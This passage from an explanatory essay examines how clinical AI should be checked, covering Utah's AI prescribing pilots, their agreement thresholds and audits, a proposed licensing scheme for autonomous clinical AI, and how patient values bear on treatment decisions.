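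So the AI gains independence mainly by agreeing with physicians, and can lose it if a patient is harmed. Agreement is a weak qualification for a model that may be better than its reviewers, because it rewards copying their mistakes. Nolla's pre-launch evidence was also based on agreement with doctors, which its AI reached in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

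The hard stops are a more objective check because a rule about pregnancy doesn't depend on anyone's treatment preferences. But a few hundred patients provide few chances to break such rules. If 5% of the first 500 patients should trigger one, an AI that caught all 25 could still miss one in nine over the long run. A monthly review of a random 10% of prescriptions is also unlikely to catch a rare mistake. If the AI makes one dangerous error in a month, the review has a 10% chance of including it.

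The pilot uses patients' results more loosely. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says that patients who don't improve move up to a clinician, and the director of Utah's AI office says that the company's monthly reports include any outcomes it has observed. A stricter test is possible because acne is visible and often responds to treatment within months. Nolla could randomly assign some patients to the AI's choice of treatment and others to a physician's, then have someone who doesn't know the assignments compare photographs taken before and after treatment. The comparison group matters because acne can improve by itself.

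The present design is reasonable for the stakes. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using the cream. Utah's agreements also require companies to treat handing a case to a person as the tool working correctly, and give them no incentive to hand off fewer cases. In Nolla's pilot, a physician selected by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews.

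Utah has set higher thresholds where a wrong prescription could do more harm, though the stages still depend on physicians agreeing with the AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 and nine in the next 1,000. For another renewal service, Doctronic, the state originally required 250 prescriptions in total before physicians stepped back. It now requires 250 in each group of medicines, so a long record with one group is no longer enough for physicians to step back from the others.

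Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what results would reverse a deployment, even if the judges' scores are still improving. Utah does this for severe side effects. With a similar rule for treatments that don't work, patients' results would affect the decision more regularly.

### A licence for clinical AI

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel make a broader proposal in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, April 2026). They propose licensing AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each one. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors.

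The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on the exams that American doctors take. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, much as new doctors do in residency, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for particular tasks in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend the next step, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last a year or two, and renewal would depend on continued monitoring. A new federal office would run the system.

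The exams test agreement with an answer key, and leading models already score close to 100% on multiple-choice tests, so this stage would exclude few of them. The supervised period relies on clinicians' opinion. Emanuel also co-wrote the paper arguing that physicians' corrections will soon make AI's decisions worse, but the two positions are compatible because a clinician can supply evidence about a model's record without having the power to overrule the model.

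Patient outcomes would matter most when a licence is renewed. Bergman says health systems must measure outcomes among their own patients, and he cites a widely used sepsis model as proof that good reports from a vendor don't guarantee good local results. I agree, but a rural clinic may see too few patients during a licence period to detect a rise in rare harms. The licensing office would have to combine results from many clinics, while each clinic checked its own results for common and obvious failures.

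An annual licence also has to account for software updates. If the developer replaces the model in March, the results from January are for a different product. The licensor could require the new version to repeat part of the supervised period, with the length depending on how much harm it could do and how many of its decisions differ from the old version's. A new version that changes one decision in 1,000 needs less supervision than one that changes one in ten, provided that someone closely reviews the changed decisions.

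### Where judgement is the standard

Tests cannot settle questions that depend on what people want. Suppose a patient has a 25% chance of a disease, and no further test is available. Treating a healthy person causes 2 units of harm. If missing the disease causes 10 units, treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease exceeds 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%, so the patient should have it. If she thinks a missed diagnosis is only twice as bad as unnecessary treatment, the harm of missing the disease is 4 units, the threshold rises to 33%, and she should not have it. Both calculations use the same medical facts and differ only in how much harm they assign to a missed diagnosis.

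The patient's own view is the standard for a decision about her treatment, so pooling patients' views would be a mistake. If 70 of 100 patients would accept an operation and 30 would refuse it, the 30 haven't made an error, and a model that recommended the operation to everyone would fail them. The right check is to explain the likely results to each patient and then ask whether she wants the plan.

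Other value judgements affect many people at once. A screening service must decide how many false alarms it will accept to find one more cancer, and it can't set a separate threshold for every woman. Doctors have no special authority here, though they know what the false alarms involve. The service should decide openly, with the people it screens, and then test whether the AI achieves the balance they chose.

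Clinicians also disagree about quality in ways that no outcome would settle, such as whether a note is complete enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI's warnings were meaningful. For such questions, the researchers recommend showing where a model judge falls within the range of clinicians' views instead of forcing those views into one right answer. But whether a note includes the doctor's instruction to call an ambulance does have a right answer, so disagreement about it means that someone has made a mistake.

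Many clinical decisions involve both a question of fact and a question of what the patient values. Trials can test whether an operation is likely to add two years to a man's life, and can correct a surgeon who is too optimistic, but it is up to the patient to decide whether two years are worth three months in hospital. If a panel votes on whether he should have the operation, its vote combines an estimate of the benefit with a guess about his preferences, and nobody can tell afterwards which one was wrong.

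### Matching the check to the job

The best check depends on how soon the hospital needs an answer, what the answer costs and whether any test can settle the question.

| Job | Decisive test? | Time and cost | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a feverish child has malaria | Usually | Minutes, cheap | Test the child, whatever the model or clinician thinks |
| Diagnose a suspicious lump | Usually | Days, some risk | Let the model or a clinician request a biopsy, and treat on the result |
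| Correct a diagnosis when no test is available in time | No | Minutes to hours | Use whichever judge has the best record on such cases, or a weighted panel |
| Choose between a model and a panel | Yes | Weeks, one test per disagreement | Test the disagreements |
| Measure how often a model is wrong | Yes | Weeks to months, hundreds of tests | Test an audit sample, with a model judge to add precision |
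| Find missed disease when the test is too risky for healthy people | Only later | Years, cheap if records exist | Follow patients through disease registers |
| Find out whether a model's treatment advice helps | Not for one patient | Months to years, expensive | Run a randomised comparison |
| Check that a note matches the conversation | Yes, the recording | Minutes, cheap | Have a model judge check each fact, and people audit a random sample |
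| Choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one | No | One or more conversations | Ask the patient |
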